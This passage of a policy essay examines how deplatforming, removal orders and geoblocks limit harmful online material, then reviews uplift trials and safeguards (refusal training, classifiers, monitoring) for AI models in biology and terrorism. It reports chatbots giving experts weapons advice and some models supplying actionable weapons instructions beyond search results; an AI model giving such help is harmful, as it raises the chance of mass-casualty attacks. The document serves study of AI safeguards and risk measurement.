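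Companies had refused to serve the forum many times before, without reducing its overall activity. Mastercard, Visa and PayPal stopped serving it in 2016, and hundreds of hosts banned it between 2014 and 2019. When a registrar dropped it in 2021, the forum had 14 days to find another, so the change caused no interruption.

In August 2022 a forum member falsely told Canadian police that a trans activist had committed murders, and police sent armed officers after her. On 22 August she began a public campaign to make Cloudflare, the forum's traffic-protection service, stop serving the site. Cloudflare did so on 3 September, citing an immediate threat to human life. A Russian competitor dropped the forum two days later, and a third protection service followed on 15 September. From late October several network operators also intermittently refused to carry the forum's traffic, including at least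 four of the roughly 15 that form the top tier of the internet.

The forum was unreachable for about 17 of the campaign's first 71 days, going by the dates that Vu and colleagues give, and the longest outages lasted about a week. Its administrator found other companies to keep it online each time, and the site was stable again from the end of October. But posts, threads, active users and traffic had all fallen by about half. Around 87 per cent of casual users left, compared with about half of the core members.

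This loss is much bigger than the outages alone would explain. Casual users may have lost the habit or not bothered to look for the new address, as Roberts's account of friction would predict. But the forum also had password breaches during the disruption, which may have made members afraid of exposure. Some activity moved to Telegram, a messaging app with public channels, and the publicity drew in newcomers who became more abusive over their first few weeks. The records stop at the end of 2022, two months after the forum stabilised, so they don't show whether the missing users returned.

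Halving a forum's activity is valuable if the harm comes from members harassing a victim or encouraging each other towards suicide. It does much less to keep people from written instructions, because an owner with a backup restores the whole archive when the site comes back, so new visitors can read all of it even if half the members have left.

Vu and colleagues concluded that court orders against one company after another are unlikely to be very effective unless the authorities can also arrest, restrain or deter the people who maintain the site. Ofcom faced the same difficulty with the suicide forum, whose provider is in the United States. Even the effects of police action may not last. After the FBI seized Raid Forums in 2022, at least three successors appeared, because other people were willing to start again.

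### Islamic State's channels on Telegram

Telegram could act more thoroughly against Islamic State than anyone could against Kiwi Farms, because one company controls every Telegram channel. Europol, the EU's police agency, organised operations against jihadist channels on Telegram in October 2018 and November 2019. *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration* compares the two operations using 7.8 million posts from 1,911 channels and groups.

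| | After October 2018 | After November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall jihadist activity | Modest effect | Large, lasting fall |
| New channels | 12 | 105 |
| Average life of a new channel | 302 days | 14 days |
| Average posts per day in a new channel | 4.6 | 56.8 |

Supporters tried to rebuild after the second operation, and they posted far more quickly while a channel lasted. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 800 posts over the life of a typical new channel, compared with 1,400 after the first operation. To keep reading, followers had to find another channel about every two weeks, when previously they had to do so about once a year.

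The operations differed mainly in persistence. In 2019 the authorities and Telegram kept removing replacement channels, whereas in 2018 most of the new channels survived. *Islamic State Adjusts Strategy to Remain on Telegram* (Gluck, 2020) described a sustained operation that had broken up the group's network, although its supporters were still adapting to stay on the platform. Activity had not recovered by the end of the study comparing the two operations.

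Supporters tried several other apps, but an audience is harder to move than an archive. ISD's *Neo-Nazi Accelerationists Seek New Digital Refuge Amid Looming Telegram Crackdown* says Islamic State had earlier tried and failed to settle on one of these apps. It also covers a neo-Nazi group with more than 13,000 Telegram subscribers that began moving to a new platform in September 2024. The move had only recently begun when the article appeared, and the group had nearly 1,000 there, under 8 per cent of its old audience.

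The 2019 operation also included action by national police, so the online removals may not fully explain the fall in public posts. Nor does that fall mean that committed supporters stopped communicating, since the most dangerous of them could use private chats. The operation is good evidence that removals can shrink an audience for propaganda, but weaker evidence about whether an attacker who wanted a manual could still get one.

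### The EU's one-hour orders

Telegram cooperated in 2019, but other companies might not. Since June 2022, the EU's regulation on terrorist content online has allowed an authority in any member state to order a host to remove such material or disable access to it within one hour of receiving the order. The regulation covers instructions for making or using weapons, explosives or dangerous substances for terrorist purposes, as well as propaganda and recruitment. It excludes material published for education, journalism, art or research.

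The regulation covers companies that store users' material and make it available to the public, including companies outside the EU that offer services there. It applies only if a company has a substantial connection to the EU, such as a large number of European users or services aimed at them, and not merely because its service is accessible from Europe. A company without an office in the EU must appoint a legal representative there. Authorities normally tell a host about the procedure at least 12 hours before sending its first removal order, and the authorities where the company is based can review an order from another country. Persistent failure to comply can lead to a fine of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.

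The regulation doesn't cover registrars, payment firms, traffic-protection services or internet providers that only carry data, so European authorities can't use it against most of the companies that keep an uncooperative site online. A host with no assets or staff in the EU can also ignore an order, as the suicide forum ignored its fine.

By the end of 2023, the European Commission knew of at least 349 removal orders, 249 of them from Germany. Large platforms voluntarily remove far more material under their own rules. The orders are more useful against a host that would otherwise take days to respond.

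Speed matters most when people view material soon after it appears. Vu and colleagues cite research on Facebook that found delayed removals achieved little because users had already finished engaging with the posts. A weapons manual stays useful for years, so removing it after a week may still be worthwhile. But readers can save it in a few minutes, and a one-hour deadline only helps if the authorities notice the material early, because the hour starts when the company gets the order, which could be months after the upload.

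A host can comply fully with the regulation by disabling access to the file throughout the EU while leaving it available elsewhere.

### Can a court order worldwide removal?

In *Google v CNIL*, European judges considered whether people's right to have certain search results about themselves delisted applies outside Europe. CNIL, the French data-protection authority, had told Google to delist such results on every version of its search engine. Google delisted them only on its European versions and offered to hide them from anyone searching in the country where the person requesting delisting lived, whichever version they used. CNIL considered this inadequate and fined Google €100,000 in 2016.

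In September 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that EU law did not require Google to delist search results worldwide. Google had to delist them on its versions for all EU countries and, if necessary, take steps that prevented or at least seriously discouraged people in the EU from finding them through other versions. The judges noted that many countries have no right to delisting or balance privacy against freedom of information differently, but they left national authorities free to order worldwide delisting in suitable cases. Nine days later, in a defamation case against Facebook, the same court held that EU law does not stop a national court from ordering a host to remove a post worldwide, within the limits of international law.

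The Australian case began in April 2024, when a church livestream captured the stabbing of a bishop in Sydney. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, ordered X to remove posts at 65 web addresses that showed the attack. X blocked the posts for users who appeared to be in Australia. The commissioner objected that Australians with VPNs could still watch the video, and asked the Federal Court to make X hide the posts from everyone.

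Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused in May to extend a temporary order requiring X to block the material worldwide. Australian law required X to take all reasonable steps to remove the material, and he held that these did not include a worldwide block. He reasoned that requiring one would let an Australian official decide what people in every other country could see, contrary to the respect that courts normally show for other countries' authority. He also noted that an American court would be highly unlikely to enforce the order. The commissioner dropped the case in June.

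The video stayed available outside Australia. That July a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, England, and prosecutors later said he had searched X for the Sydney stabbing shortly before leaving home. We can't tell whether the video influenced him, since he had been collecting violent material for a long time. But an Australian geoblock could not stop someone in England from watching it, and British authorities had no particular reason to act on an attack in Sydney before it mattered to them.

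A court can order a company to remove material worldwide, but the order works only if the company is willing to comply or has something to lose in that court's country. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide in a dispute over trade secrets. Google then obtained a ruling from a federal court in California that the order was unenforceable in the United States. Canadian courts could still penalise Google in Canada, where it does business, but they would have had no such power over the provider of the suicide forum.

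### What American law protects

American law is central to these disputes because many publishers and companies are in the United States. The First Amendment prevents the government from banning most speech, including much that other democracies prohibit. It does not stop private companies from refusing customers, so Cloudflare could drop Kiwi Farms without a court order. Federal law also shields forum owners from most lawsuits over what their users write.

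This protection has limits. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court considered the case of a former nurse who had sought out suicidal people online, including a man in England. The court struck down the state's bans on advising or encouraging suicide but upheld its ban on assisting suicide, which can cover words that give a particular person what he needs to carry it out. A lower court later convicted the nurse of assisting the Englishman's suicide. The federal law on bomb-making instructions similarly distinguishes between helping a known person and publishing to everyone.

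A foreign regulator also has trouble collecting money. American courts traditionally decline to enforce other countries' penalties. Ofcom acknowledges that recovering a fine from a provider without British assets can depend on whether a foreign court will recognise a British judgment, but it has still begun work on collecting the suicide forum's debt. The message board 4chan, which Ofcom has fined a total of £520,000, sued the regulator in Washington. According to *The First Amendment Is American. The Fight for It Is Global*, an advocacy article, the court dismissed the suit in September 2026 because foreign government bodies have immunity, without ruling on the First Amendment.

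Many American companies comply anyway. According to the same article, Preston Byrne, a lawyer for some of Ofcom's American targets, counted 197 such targets and said only four American companies had refused to comply. He opposes the British law, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate its success. Foreign rules therefore seem to work on most ordinary businesses and to fail mainly with the few owners who care more about keeping a site open than about their dealings abroad.

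The US government has taken the companies' side. In December 2025 the State Department imposed visa restrictions on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. They were Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had helped create the bloc's main law on online platforms, and four people from organisations that campaign against online hate or disinformation. A federal judge temporarily blocked the government from detaining one of the four, Imran Ahmed, who lived legally in the United States. The restrictions don't change any European law, but officials and campaigners now have to consider whether their work could get them barred from the United States.

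In February 2026 the State Department planned a more direct response, a portal called freedom.gov that would let people abroad reach material blocked in their own countries. Fox News' *US to unveil platform aiming to bypass internet censorship* described it as a standalone app that would start with one click and keep no record of users' activity. Kundu's *A new US government site could help users worldwide access blocked content* cited a Reuters report that officials planned to route visitors' traffic through US servers and that government lawyers had raised concerns. The department denied this and said it was not aiming the project specifically at Europe.

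The app was supposed to arrive within weeks, but about six months after the announcement, The New World's *Trump’s Freedom website is a let-down* found only a basic page with the message "Freedom is coming." The magazine added that the administration had meanwhile ended about $150 million a year in support for journalism and information projects abroad, including some anti-censorship tools.

If the portal launches, its effect on filtering will depend on who uses it. Determined seekers already have VPNs. A simple app with official backing could matter more to people who have never bothered to get one, who are the people geoblocks and ISP blocks mostly stop. Unless its operators excluded some sites, the app would also give access to the suicide forum as easily as to a banned political site.

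### Whose rules should apply?

If any country could order worldwide removal, publishers would have to follow the strictest law on each subject, and governments with little respect for free speech would gain the same power as Australia or France. Even local blocks can serve such governments. In *HRF Condemns WP Engine for Blocking the Tyranny Tracker in Russia* (2026), the Human Rights Foundation complained that a hosting company had made its website inaccessible in Russia without a court order. Readers elsewhere could still open the site, but a worldwide removal would have let the Russian government control what they read too.

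Refusing all such orders also has a drawback. Material that is legal in just one well-connected country is then available everywhere to anyone prepared to use a VPN, so the most permissive country in effect sets the rule for those users. British families bear some of the consequences of the American law that protects the suicide forum, though British voters had no say in it. The United States also does not always leave publishing decisions to other countries. It used its control over payments and domain names to cut off the Italian provider, along with thousands of users in countries where their blogs were legal.

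Geoblocks are a reasonable compromise when the main danger is to people inside the country that wants the material blocked. A British geoblock on a suicide forum can protect many British people even if the site stays open in America. Geoblocks are much less suitable for weapons information, because an attacker can read it in one country and kill people in another. Worldwide removal would help more, but it is harder to achieve because many copies exist and American law protects most general manuals.

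Governments have had more success where their laws already agree. Images of child sexual abuse are illegal in nearly every country, including the United States, so a site that carries them can operate openly in few places, and police in most countries can pursue its owner. Countries might reach a similar agreement on instructions for mass-casualty weapons if it covered only specific technical details with little lawful use. Agreeing on information about suicide methods would be much harder, because countries differ over assisted dying as well as free speech, and some of that information has a lawful purpose where doctors may help a patient to die.

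## Does an AI model help a novice more than a search engine does?

Keeping people off a foreign website requires help from a court, an internet provider or the site's owner. A company that runs a closed AI model can act alone, because it can make the model refuse a question wherever the user lives. But a user who is refused can still search the rest of the internet, so the refusal can prevent at most the help the model would have given beyond what the user could find there.

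A refusal lowers one person's chance of causing harm by b × (p − q), according to the formula for harm avoided. Since b is at most 1, the reduction can't be larger than the uplift, p − q. If the answer would have raised the person's chance from 2 to 3 per cent, even a perfect refusal would lower it by only one percentage point.

Researchers estimate uplift, the help a model adds beyond an internet search, by giving one group a model and the internet, another group the internet alone, and both the same task. A model's score on a biology exam doesn't measure uplift, because a patient searcher might have found the same answers. Participants are assigned at random because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more eager than those who don't. Ideally the model's safeguards are off, since otherwise its refusals hide some of the uplift. Nobody can run such a trial with real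 attackers, so researchers use substitute tasks, such as exam questions, plans on paper or harmless laboratory work.

### What a model might add to a search

A search engine mainly returns a list of pages. The user has to pick the reliable ones, combine them and work out how advice written for someone else applies to their own equipment or mistake. An AI model can do some of that work by selecting the relevant facts, combining them into one plan and adapting it to the user's situation. If the user describes what went wrong, the model can suggest a correction.

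A model could help a novice more than a search engine does even if it supplies only public facts, so finding the same facts online doesn't prove that the model adds nothing. But a novice could also do worse with a model than with a search engine, if they waste days on its bad advice.

### The first trials, in 2024

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, summarises the results of two early comparisons, which RAND and OpenAI published in 2024. RAND's participants planned biological attacks on paper, some with a language model and some without, and RAND found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI tested 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, on questions about creating biological threats. They were at most slightly more accurate with GPT-4 than with the internet alone, and the difference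 could have been chance.

OpenAI's study tested the company's own product, using a research version of GPT-4 that would answer sensitive questions. RAND's teams used public models and sometimes ran into refusals.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and models soon became much better at biology. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The 2024 results can't show how much a model like o3 would help a novice.

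### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with hands-on work. Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had involved ten people or fewer. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. About four in five were undergraduates, and half had backgrounds in biological subjects.

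A random draw gave 77 participants the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so refusals should have had little effect on the result. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the draw, and the staff who judged the work did not know which group it came from.

The participants came in for four hours a day, five days a week, from late June to late August 2025. Their five tasks were to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive and growing, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus, and measure an amount of RNA. Together these imitate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

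The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: cell growth, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 per cent) did so, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell task, 68.8 per cent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 smaller steps, and at 21 of these, more people reached the step with models than with the internet alone. The exception was the final step of DNA assembly, where models often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

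This partial progress is hard to interpret because the trial stopped after eight weeks. Given a year, the people with models might have used their lead to complete more tasks, or the internet group might have caught up. If the internet group had caught up, a model's refusal to help would only have delayed a novice.

### What nine successes can rule out

The trial had only nine completions in total, too few to distinguish a useless model from a moderately useful one. By a standard calculation from the two counts, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 7 points in favour of the group with models. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. The result is strong evidence against a gain that large, at least for these participants, models and amount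 of time, but it is compatible with models doubling the completion rate.

Because completions were rare, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that a person with AI was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helped at all at about 86 per cent.

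A ratio like this has to be combined with the success rate without AI before it says anything about refusals. If that rate is q and the ratio is R, the uplift is

p − q = q × (R − 1)

A ratio of 1.42 would raise the success rate by 21 percentage points on a task that half of internet users complete, but by only 0.04 points on a task that one in 1,000 complete. The smaller rise could still matter if one success would kill thousands, but no trial of this size could detect it. Even detecting a rise from 5 to 7 per cent with the usual reliability would require about 2,200 people in each group.

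The five people who finished without AI show that a novice with a search engine can sometimes learn these techniques in two months, even if every AI model refuses to help. However, the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. An attacker would have to find equipment and materials and join the steps together, all without attracting attention.

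Most specialists had expected a larger effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) to predict the result. Hong and colleagues report forecast completion rates of 12 per cent without models and 27 per cent with them. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR, said that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the outcome. That seems reasonable if the reductions were small enough to account for how few people finished.

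### Why YouTube came first

Participants with access to AI models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration teaches some laboratory skills better than text does. A video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them, or what healthy cells look like, and much of this is hard to put into words.

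This ranking compared YouTube with each model separately, so it may understate how useful AI was as a whole. Some participants also made limited use of the models, and four in ten never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failing experiment is an obvious thing to ask about. But participants who used the models more did no better at the cell task, so asking more questions was apparently not enough. Between weeks two and eight, people with models came to think them less helpful, while people without them grew more confident that models would have helped.

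YouTube's popularity with novices also points to a limit on filtering. The videos they found useful teach ordinary techniques, such as growing cells, that students and technicians need every day. A company can make its model refuse questions about a dangerous virus, but hardly anyone would support removing all of those videos.

Active Site, a non-profit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the trial. The funders were Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies. Two of these funders had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, and staff from several AI companies helped design and run the trial. The funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure before they started. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*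 reports both no significant advantage on the main measure and a positive trend in the smaller steps.

### Much better answers at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect when novices worked only at a computer. Their 57 participants worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47 with technical backgrounds did coding and design tasks, each with either models or only the internet. The models dated from the first half of 2025, like most of those in the laboratory trial.

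The headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, or roughly three and a half times. Results varied a good deal between tests:

| Test | Internet only | With models | Experts, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
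| Work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| A coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | Not tested |
| A long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | Not tested |

On the troubleshooting and pathogen tests, novices with models beat the experts. But the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30, so the comparison favors the novices. The comparison between the two groups of novices is more reliable because both had the same time limits.

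Unlike the other tasks, the long virology task showed no advantage for participants who used a model. It was also the only task for which Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the scientific paper describing the relevant method. Perhaps models help largely by finding the right source among thousands, and a person who already has that source needs less help. But this is one task with about 15 participants, and an error in its instructions and some refusals complicate the comparison.

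An analysis of what participants wrote also found that people with models corrected major errors much more often in their answers. But participants seldom chose error detection as the most useful help they had received, and preferred explanations and information retrieval. They may not have noticed the most important corrections.

Many participants got less from the models than they could have. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3 per cent, while the best model alone scored 49.2 per cent. People who learn to use models better, or simply trust them more on questions like these, could therefore gain more than these novices did. But trusting a model completely is more dangerous in a laboratory, where success requires more than choosing the right answer from a list.

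Unlike the laboratory trial, this study left the models' safeguards on. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 per cent of participants with models had little difficulty getting information that could serve both research and harm, based on written notes that contained no sign of difficulty. An AI system sorted the notes imperfectly. It also recorded refusals by a model for about 22 per cent of participants in the internet-only condition, who were not supposed to be using a model.

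Even so, accuracy probably would not have risen so much if refusals had regularly stopped people. Participants could choose among several models, so if one refused, they could try another. But the questions were mostly exam problems, many of which a model might reasonably answer for a student. The figure does not show how often the same models would have helped someone who openly asked how to make a weapon.

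Safeguards have also changed since then. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explained that Fable 5 passed such dual-use requests, including those about virology, to a less capable model. The 89.6 per cent figure reflects the safeguards of 2025, so a repeat of the study could produce a very different result.

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, ran the study with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that had helped create several of the tests. The acknowledgements list no outside funder. Both organisations assess AI risks, so they have some professional interest in the subject, but the scores come from fixed answers or marking schemes.

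### Why both results can be right

The two studies measured different parts of a task. Exam answers come closest to measuring k, the chance that someone works out what to do. The laboratory trial also measured part of r, the chance that they then manage everything else. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly concludes that uplift may be much greater in digital analysis than in physical work.

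A large gain in knowledge can easily go undetected in a laboratory study, as an invented example shows. Suppose models raise the chance that a novice works out a procedure from 5 to 17 per cent, the same increase as in accuracy on the exams. Suppose also that one in ten of those who work it out can carry it out. Success then rises from 0.5 to 1.7 per cent. In groups the size of Hong and colleagues', the expected number of successes would be 0.4 without models and 1.3 with them. Models would have more than tripled the success rate, but groups that size would be too small to show it.

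A novice also has to complete every task in a sequence to succeed. Help with growing cells is not enough for someone who cannot assemble the DNA, the step where the models made serious errors. In an exam, by contrast, each correct answer counts even if the next one is wrong.

The participants also differed in their experience with AI. Some of those who took the exams had already tested AI models or written prompts for them, while the laboratory novices mostly had their four hours of training and whatever they picked up during the study. Part of the gap may therefore close as people become more used to AI, even if the models don't change.

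The exam results are still relevant to filtering. The laboratory result is no reassurance about tasks in which r is already high, such as those involving information about suicide, which neither study tested.

### People who already have training

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers should worry less about novices. Experts can turn good advice into results, so models are likely to make them dangerous first. The formula for uplift, (k − k′) × r, supports this when one novice is compared with one expert. Suppose a model adds 12 percentage points to a novice's chance of knowing what to do, but he has only a 1 per cent chance of managing the rest. His uplift is 0.12 points. If the model adds only 5 points for a trained biologist, who has a 30 per cent chance of managing the rest, the uplift is 1.5 points, more than twelve times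 as large. However, there are far more novices than biologists, and the formula doesn't account for how many of either want to hurt anyone.

OpenAI's 2024 test gave a weak hint of this. With GPT-4, experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, but both gains could have been due to chance.

Newer evidence comes from Anthropic's system cards, its reports on new models. For the April 2026 card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates but no weapons background to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Six had only the internet, ten had an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Each had 16 hours. Graders checked 18 points where a mistake would make the entire procedure fail.

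The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than those with only the internet. They made 4.3 critical mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and Anthropic cautions that even a perfect one would be difficult to carry out. The model alone averaged 4.0 critical mistakes, so the biologists' training apparently added little. Like Zhang and colleagues' exercise, this one was done on paper, and it also supports the conclusion that models improve what people can write.

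In June 2026, Anthropic reported a smaller comparison for Claude Mythos 5, in which seven chemists with doctorates had the model and three had only the internet. The company described the uplift as significant. With only three people in the control group, one unusually good or bad chemist could change the result. The participants' plans also had practical gaps that the model could not fill.

Anthropic also gave teams a beneficial task, designing a defence against an engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using AI. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with plant disease specialists. The teams did the work in 16 hours, and graders estimated that it would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. If that is right, a model can save a trained person a lot of time even where it adds no secret knowledge. But no team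 tried the task without AI, so the estimate rests on the graders' judgement.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with a newer model for its *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. This time the specialists did slightly better, though graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise again had no internet-only group to test that claim.

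For the weapons-related part of the September card, experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved them meaningful time. Two of the chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated it 0. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while the others carried them forward. Such ratings can't replace a trial, because experts have to imagine how they would have done without the model.

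Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests on its own models, and outside specialists did some of the grading. It has reasons to want a low estimate of the danger, which makes a release easier to defend, but also a high estimate of the model's ability. The tests are still useful because they cover models and people that the larger trials do not.

The strongest trials concern older models because they take so long to complete. METR explains that a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, whereas the laboratory trial occupied a team of four for more than a year. Four leading models came out while it was running. The METR post proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to show how far quicker tests can be trusted. Until then, the 2025 laboratory result is a poor guide to the models of late 2026, which are much more capable.

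### The search engine is changing too

Search engines now show AI-written answers above some of their results. Both of the larger trials kept these answers from their internet-only groups. Hong and colleagues blocked them along with the chatbots, and Zhang and colleagues had people use a version of Google's results that leaves them out. This was a sensible way to measure what AI adds, but a person who turns to a search engine after an AI model refuses to help may now get an AI's help there.

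The right comparison therefore depends on the decision being made. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice succeeds at a task 5 per cent of the time using a search engine without AI answers, 8 per cent using one with AI answers and 12 per cent using a chatbot. AI as a whole has raised the success rate by 7 percentage points. But if the chatbot refuses and the novice goes back to the search engine with AI answers, the refusal lowers the rate by at most 4 points.

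Anthropic has used two different baselines for uplift. When it announced Fable 5, it defined the risk as help that a malicious person could not have got from other sources, such as search engines. In the Mythos Preview card, it measured uplift against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker. A fixed baseline helps track how much more dangerous AI has become, but it overstates what one company's refusals can achieve because it counts help that people can now get from other companies' products.

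The AI built into search engines may help novices more with some subjects than others. It might explain how to grow cells but refuse to discuss a dangerous virus, leaving the user with ordinary links. Trials based on harmless laboratory work would then overstate how much AI help a user could get from a search engine after an AI model refused a request.

Researchers could measure this by adding a third group that uses search engines as they normally appear. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and METR notes that most of the expense is fixed, so testing an additional model is straightforward once the participants are there. But a third group would need its own participants, and many of them, because completion rates are around 6 per cent.

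## Do AI refusals withhold anything a search would not return?

Sceptics doubt that refusals withhold much. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) summarises their view that chatbots present what is already on the internet.

AI companies make much the same argument when their models answer questions they perhaps should have refused. In April 2026, biosecurity experts told the New York Times that several chatbots had given them detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). If that were true of every dangerous answer, refusals would withhold nothing, and the companies would have little reason to keep them.

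One of those experts, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, described how a chatbot he was testing added unrequested steps to a hypothetical attack. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said. An ordinary search doesn't do this, so it is much less useful to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

### How a closed model withholds an answer

A company that runs a closed model usually protects it in several ways, starting with training it to refuse. The company rewards the model for declining certain requests until it tends to do so without further instruction. In the simplest version, the model either answers in full or declines. OpenAI moved away from this approach because, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), refusals depended more on how malicious a request sounded than on how dangerous the answer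 would be. This is a problem in biology and computer security, where the answers to many questions have both innocent and harmful uses.

OpenAI now trains its models to give partial answers too. A model can explain a subject in general terms and leave out the operational detail. During training, graders score each response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (h) and for safety (s), and the reward is

reward = h × s

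In an example with invented scores, a complete but dangerous answer might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which multiply to a reward of 0. A curt refusal might get 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a useful overview without the dangerous detail might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the overview.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. The model trained to give partial answers was safer on requests with both innocent and harmful uses, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. Under its policy, OpenAI now considers something close to uplift, namely whether a response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, for example by giving a procedure or helping to fix a failed step.

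Classifiers are separate programs that check the user's question or the model's answer and can stop the exchange. A company can add or tighten one without retraining the model. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro twice with the same dangerous biology prompts. Gemini refused 45.5 per cent of them in May 2026 and 73.5 per cent in July. None of the May refusals came from a filter outside the model, but almost all of the July refusals did. The model still answered nearly all the harmless questions.

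The last layer is monitoring. Automated systems flag suspicious conversations, employees review some of them, and the company can ban the account. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and later reported banning 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. These totals cover violations of every kind, including use from countries where the company doesn't offer its models, so they are little help in estimating how many bans involved weapons.

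Search engines have weaker versions of most of these protections.

| Closed AI model | Nearest equivalent in a search engine |
|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Delisting a page or moving it down the results |
| Partial answer | None for ordinary links, which lead to the whole page |
| Classifier | Filtered results or a warning for certain searches |
| Monitoring and bans | Records of searches, though people can search without an account |

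A search company decides which pages to show, but it can't remove one dangerous paragraph from somebody else's page. It also learns less about its users than an AI company does, because a search is often only a few words long, while someone asking an AI model for help may describe their equipment, their plan and what went wrong.

### A benchmark that used web searches as its baseline

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with technology companies to counter terrorist use of their services, tried to measure how much chatbots add to a web search. For a pilot published in July 2026, it graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. For comparison, its software ran equivalent web searches and collected what a competent person could find in a similar time. It then judged whether each model's response went further than the search results.

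About a third of the responses gave real help that an ordinary search would not. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond publicly available information, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on. These results are direct evidence against the claim that chatbots only repeat what a search would return, and they are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that novices with AI gave better exam answers.

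The count of 15 models doesn't measure how often this happens, though, because a model is counted whether it goes beyond the baseline once or every time. If a model answers 30 weapons questions and each answer has a 3 per cent chance of going beyond the baseline, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97^30, or about 60 per cent.

The overall share also includes two models, out of 27, that had their safeguards removed and complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, and all of those two models' compliant answers counted as real assistance, the share for the other 25 would be about 28 per cent. Only four of the 27 were closed models, so the average mostly reflects models that anyone can download. Anthropic's Claude, a closed model, was among the safest in the pilot, but so was an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi.

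The baseline probably represents casual seekers better than determined ones. Someone prepared to spend weeks on forums and in libraries could find more than a quick set of searches would return, which would reduce the model's advantage. Nobody tried to carry out the instructions.

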